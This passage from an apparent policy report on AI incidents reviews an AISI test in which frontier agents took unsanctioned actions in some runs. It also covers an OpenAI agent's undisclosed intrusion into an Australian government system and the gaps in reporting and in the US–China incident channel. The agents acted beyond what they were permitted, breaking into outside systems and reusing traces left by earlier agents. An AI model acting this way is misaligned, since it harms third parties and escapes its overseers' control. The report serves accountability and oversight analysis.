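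It also published enough detail for readers to check how it presented the numbers. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. But nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, so the share for that model was 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs, or 3%, and the other five models in none of 44. Some agents found and reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent and none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often the models misbehave.

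AISI found the problem partly by luck. The exercise was meant to compare two simulated networks, and general security monitoring caught the agents. AISI therefore gave itself too much credit when it called what they did "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

AISI planned an independent review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope when the report came out. METR has the advantage of not answering to British ministers, but it also tests frontier models, so it shares AISI's interest in keeping permissive tests acceptable. The National Cyber Security Centre could usefully join the review because it knows how to secure a network and does not depend on developers for access to their models.

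### The US–China incident channel

If an AI agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, that government could mistake it for a hostile state's agent. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement reported by The Express Tribune called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

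Neither government appears to have said which office answers a call on the channel, what counts as an incident or how soon one side must warn the other. It is also unclear whether anyone has used the channel, or whether the exchange due by November took place.

The Medicare breach shows why those details matter. If the agent had got into a Chinese ministry's website on 18 June, and OpenAI had told the US government as slowly as it told Australia, Washington would have had nothing to pass on for almost three months. If Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion to American computers in the meantime, they could have used the channel to ask about it. American officials would then have had to ask every major developer, but OpenAI itself did not know about the breach until August, so a denial given in good faith in July would have been false.

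The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, because an official who can say "we are checking" may gain time. But governments can use it for early warnings only if their own companies report to them promptly.

### Which function failed, and whether structure mattered

In the Hugging Face case, the US government lacked the investigative part of emergency response. OpenAI set the questions for the inquiry, rather than a public body with a duty to investigate and the power to demand evidence. Merging the government's AI offices would not have changed this, because none of them is known to have had the facts before OpenAI did. A separate investigator, like the review board that CNAS proposed, would probably have made the inquiry more complete. It would not have stopped the attack, which had ended at least a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

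Australia's most damaging gap was in policy preparation, because it had not required AI developers to report such breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that reporting was at their discretion. The response also failed at the start because Services Australia did not detect the intrusion. Better assessment would probably have made little difference, since the agent was an internal OpenAI system that the AI Safety Institute may never have been able to test.

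A single Australian AI agency could have saved at most the last nine of the 92 days, and only if OpenAI had written to it instead of the inbox for software flaws that it actually used. Requiring Services Australia to forward any report of an AI-caused intrusion within a day would have saved most of those nine days at almost no cost. Neither change would have kept the agent out, but an earlier report from OpenAI would have let Services Australia fix the flaw before someone malicious found it.

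AISI's assessment failed because the test put outsiders at risk. The emergency response worked once the alert came. Combining the functions helped, because the people who could read the agents' records could also switch the agents off. A separate emergency office would first have had to find out what was running. Separation would have been more useful beforehand. A reviewer outside the testing team, with no stake in getting the most realistic result, could have asked why agents with their safeguards disabled needed access to the whole internet when the stated purpose was to download tools.
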